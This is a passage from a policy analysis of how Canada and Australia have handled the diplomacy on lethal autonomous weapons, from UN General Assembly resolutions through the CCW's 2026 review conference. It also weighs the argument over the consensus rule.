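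This was a change of policy. According to *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons* (2020), by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, the government had until then argued that existing IHL was sufficient, and that a ban was unnecessary if weapons that made their own decisions were already illegal.

Little seems to have followed. In February 2020 officials sent the minister a memorandum on delivering the priority, as the title of Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020) shows. But Canada did not speak during a week of CCW sessions that September, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada's efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. In January 2021 Trudeau told Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, that his new instructions did not replace earlier commitments, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's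 *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021). The goal of a ban therefore remained in place, at least formally.

In its May 2024 reply, Canada kept part of that goal. It still opposed fully autonomous weapons and was willing to support a principle prohibiting weapons incompatible with IHL. The letter did not mention a treaty, so a defender of the government could argue that such a principle would amount to the ban Trudeau had in mind if every state accepted it.

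That reading is generous, because an instruction to work towards a ban makes sense only if there isn't one yet, whereas Canada treated the weapons as already unlawful in its reply and questioned what a new instrument would add. This is close to the position that Project Ploughshares attributed to Canada before 2019. The main difference is that Canada now listed a treaty among the options. Canada was not defying a current instruction, because the letter was addressed to a minister who had left the post more than three years earlier, but its reply fell well short of what the government had promised in 2019.

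### Does existing law leave gaps?

The ICRC, which had sent its own reply in March, answered Canada's question directly. It said that states disagree about the limits IHL sets, so new rules are urgently needed to make the law certain.

The Canadian and Australian replies support the first part of that argument, because the two countries described the place of human control in existing law differently even though they are close partners and co-sponsored the same draft articles. The ICRC took a third position, that IHL does not always require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in each attack. A commander cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage without being able to anticipate both.

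States could resolve this kind of uncertainty without a treaty by agreeing on an interpretation, as Australia proposed. Supporters of a treaty reply that negotiating one is a good way to reach such an agreement, and several states told the Secretary-General that they wanted a treaty partly to clarify how IHL applies. Australia's order of work depends on governments settling their differences more easily before negotiations than during them. Australia offered the committee no evidence that they would, and nearly ten years of talks in Geneva had not produced an agreed definition of the weapons.

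The ICRC also proposed rules that would go beyond interpreting existing law. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use a target profile representing people. It argued that such a profile is unlikely to capture all the signs that someone is surrendering, wounded or otherwise protected. It also argued on ethical grounds that killing a person through a machine process undermines the dignity of the victim and the agency of the user.

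Suppose an army programs a loitering munition to attack anyone carrying a rifle and sends it over a trench line where there are no civilians. Enemy combatants are lawful targets, so existing law does not prohibit the attack merely because a machine selects them. Its legality would depend on how well the munition could recognise a surrendering soldier. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit the army from using the munition at all.

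For autonomous weapons that attack objects, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as radars. This would rule out a warehouse where soldiers have stored ammunition, although existing law allows attacks on such a building while it is serving a military purpose. The ICRC would also limit where and how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. As far as feasible, users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, and a weapon that did not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself.

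Canada could have argued that these proposals were unnecessary or unwise. A ban on targeting people might deprive an army of a weapon that is more accurate than frightened soldiers, and some states told the Secretary-General that applying IHL properly was the best way to deal with ethical concerns. It is harder to see why Canada found the gaps unclear, because the ICRC had published its position in 2021, three years before Canada replied.

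## What they have done since, in New York and Geneva

Canada and Australia also voted for the General Assembly's next two resolutions on autonomous weapons, Resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024 and Resolution 80/57 on 1 December 2025. Each resolution covered slightly more than the one before it.

| Resolution | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Assembly (yes–no–abstain) | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
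| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General and a further debate |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | A call to finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |

### Two more resolutions

The Assembly's Resolution 79/62 created what Human Rights Watch (2024) called a new forum under UN auspices. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* stressed that the talks would include all states for the first time.

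This text was awkward for Australia, which had said in 2023 that it opposed parallel processes harmful to the CCW. Russia had warned at the same meeting that the first resolution would move the subject out of Geneva, and a year later the Assembly did open a second forum for it. Australia could still vote yes without contradicting itself, because the Assembly had arranged only discussions, not negotiations. Its vote suggests that it did not consider two days of talks a threat to the CCW.

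Some of the states that supported the resolution had doubts about parts of it. The committee held 19 separate votes on paragraphs, according to Reaching Critical Will. Five consecutive operative paragraphs received between 131 and 135 yes votes, while the other four operative paragraphs put to a vote received between 143 and 148. In 2023 Canada and Australia voted for every contested paragraph. The 2024 totals do not show whether they did so again.

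In resolution 80/57, the Assembly went further and called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. By voting yes, Australia accepted that the work should lead towards negotiations, two years after saying that the time was not right for a treaty. It could reconcile the two positions because "future" sets no date and the instrument might not be binding. Canada had less to reconcile because it had already accepted in 2024 that a treaty was one option.

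According to the UN General Assembly text of 14 October, the 21 states that submitted the 2025 draft included New Zealand but not Canada or Australia. Neither Canada nor Australia explained its vote in its own name in 2024 or 2025. The United States gave an explanation for a group of states in 2024, and the United Kingdom did so in 2025, but Reaching Critical Will does not list the members of either group, so Canada or Australia may have belonged to one or both. Australia's "not yet right" of 2023 therefore remains the only explanation either government has given the committee on its own behalf.

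The American position had changed more visibly. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia were the three states that requested votes on the draft, and the United States explained its position separately from the British group. On the day of the committee vote, its delegate spoke against a different resolution on military AI and said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025)). Canada and Australia were now supporting a kind of UN work that their closest ally rejected in principle, so their votes in 2025 are better evidence of their own preferences than their votes in 2023, when the United States was also in favour.

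The Assembly returned to the subject in autumn 2026, and Stop Killer Robots reported the result under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Canada and Australia were probably among the 163, given their three earlier yes votes, but the total doesn't identify the individual states.

### The New York consultations of May 2025

The talks the Assembly had ordered took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and the ICRC's president spoke at the opening, and Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, then briefed the meeting on the work in Geneva. Australia and Canada spoke after that briefing, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Australia spoke first, for a group of states the list does not name, and Canada spoke for itself after more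 than 20 other delegations.

Canada may have joined Australia's group statement as well as making its own, since governments can do both. Japan and the United Kingdom, which also sponsored the draft articles, do not appear on the list under their own names. They may have joined Australia's statement too, but their absence from the list doesn't prove it.

The organisers held sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Neither Australia nor Canada is listed as a speaker in any of them, while Austria spoke in all five. Canada had raised algorithmic bias and harm to women and children in its 2024 reply, and these sessions were an obvious place to pursue both, though it may have covered them in its single statement. Still, both governments used the New York forum mainly to talk about Geneva, as did the United States, South Korea, China and India.

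Russia later dismissed the consultations as a repetition of familiar positions by a limited number of states. It is right that attendance was limited, since the list names only about 40 of the 193 UN members. But Kiribati spoke in three sessions, and it could not have spoken as a party in Geneva because it has not joined the CCW. The value of an open forum depends partly on how much weight one gives to countries that will never build these weapons but might have them used on their territory.

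### The rolling text

In its reply to the Secretary-General, Canada welcomed the GGE's November 2023 mandate, which ran until the 2026 review conference. From 2024 the Dutch chair developed the elements of an instrument through a rolling text, a working draft he revised from session to session.

Australia and Canada took an active part. At the March 2026 session, 49 countries spoke for themselves or for a group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. Australia came next, and Canada also spoke at least five times. By the last morning of the final session, on 4 September 2026, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken at least ten times.

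Counting speeches shows which delegations cared about the wording, but not whether they were trying to strengthen or weaken it. The two governments' 2024 replies at least show what the difficulties were, and one was human control. If a draft rule had required the crew of a loitering munition to be able to call it off at any time before it struck, Australia would have had to change its position to accept the rule, because it opposed any standard of human control separate from IHL. Canada would have had to say how much control it thought IHL required.

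The other difficulty was whether the text would be legally binding. The mandate allowed for either a treaty or a non-binding text like the draft articles, so delegations could work on the same paragraphs while expecting them to become law, guidelines or something in between. This made progress on the wording easier and postponed the argument over its legal status.

Meanwhile, a growing number of states said the text was ready. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 countries calling the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. Automated Decision Research counted 46 supporting states by the end of that year. It counted 26 more in March 2026, many of them through a statement by the African Group, and another four in September. Seventy of these 76 states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

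These calls were less demanding than calls for a treaty. The states wanted negotiations inside the CCW, where consensus would still apply, and some of them had never explicitly supported a binding instrument. Canada could have joined them and kept its doubts about what a treaty would add. To join, Australia would have had to decide that states now understood the existing law well enough. The totals do not show whether either government joined.

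In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that the 128 countries had agreed on a text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and "their allies" of trying to weaken it. She may have meant Canada or Australia, but the phrase is too vague to be evidence against either.

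The agreement affected both countries' stated reasons for waiting. Its text is the closest the GGE has come to the shared understanding of the law that Australia wanted first. Canada had been unsure what a treaty might contain, and now had a list of possible contents that every party had accepted, at least as elements. Australia could still object that states may agree on words and apply them differently, and Canada that the elements might work just as well without binding force. Both objections are reasonable, but they are narrower than those of 2024.

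### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW parties met in Geneva in the week of 16 November for the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what would follow the GGE's expiring mandate. By then, Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states, including some outside the CCW, that had expressed general support for a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged governments to use the conference to secure a mandate to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons.

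Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Canada and Australia were not among the seven.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which drew on reports by NPR and Politico, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto. By Friday they were running out of time, and BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) singled out Russia for the slow pace.

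Negotiators announced at 4:30 on Saturday morning that the parties had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law. Government experts are due to present their work in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, so the result could be a treaty or a set of optional rules. It still goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group was to formulate only the elements of an instrument.

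Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would focus on its shortcomings. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result.

The press accounts of the conference contain no statement by Canada or Australia. Because the parties decided by consensus, there is no roll call either. Both governments let the decision pass, but consensus requires only that no party object, so this does not show whether they welcomed it, regretted it or were indifferent.

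Canada's and Australia's allies took different positions from one another, which is one reason not to infer the two countries' views from their alliances. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" short of a binding protocol. New Zealand was one of the seven proposers. The diplomats' list includes four of the governments behind the draft articles and leaves out Australia, Canada and Poland. The omission is weak evidence of their positions, since a delegation can oppose a treaty quietly if others are already opposing it openly.

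The result suits the position Australia took in 2023, since work continues in the CCW by consensus, with no commitment to a binding text. In September, Australia accepted that states had an agreed set of elements, but it did not join the proposal to start negotiating on them. Its condition for a treaty allows for at least two more years of waiting, and it has still not said what would meet that condition.

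Canada's position is harder to judge. It could have signalled that its question about gaps in the law now had an answer by joining the seven proposers. Its absence doesn't show that it still considers the question open, because nearly all the states that favour a treaty were absent from that list too. Canada's government once instructed its foreign minister to work towards a ban, but Canada was not one of the countries leading the attempt to negotiate one.

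### The argument over consensus

The week's events strengthened the case against the CCW. One state held up the work of 127 others, and as the deadline approached, the supporters of binding rules made most of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Consensus tends to produce this result because governments that want new rules lose more when talks collapse than governments that are content with the present situation.

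The usual reply is that a treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which supporters led by Canada negotiated outside the CCW after talks there had produced only partial restrictions. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Support for the Assembly's annual resolution on the treaty fell from 172 votes in 2024 to 159 in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's lists.

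Autonomous weapons may suit this approach even less well. Many armies could tolerate the loss of landmines, but a state that expects its enemy to use autonomous weapons at machine speed may think it cannot do without them.

But even a CCW protocol that Russia and the United States helped to write would not bind them unless they chose to join. The consensus rule means they must agree to the wording, which may make them more likely to join, but it also lets them shape or block the text. A treaty can also influence states that do not join, by making a weapon harder to export or to use alongside allies who have renounced it.

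The 2026 decision offers some support for the defenders of consensus. The United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines and Russia had resisted any formal negotiations, yet neither blocked a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. A vote could have produced a stronger mandate, but both countries might have ignored it.

A vote might also have been closer than the campaign's figures suggest. The 70 CCW parties that had endorsed the text as a basis for negotiations are a majority of the 128, but fall short of the 86 needed for two thirds, a common threshold at treaty conferences. Supporters would have better odds in the General Assembly, where more states could take part.

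Even governments that prefer Geneva have reason to keep other forums open, because a state blocking consensus has more reason to compromise if the others can credibly take the subject elsewhere. Australia's opposition to a parallel process, which it repeated in 2024, therefore weakens one of the few sources of pressure on Russia in the forum that Australia wants to succeed. Canada has not ruled out other forums, and it has led a treaty process outside the CCW before.
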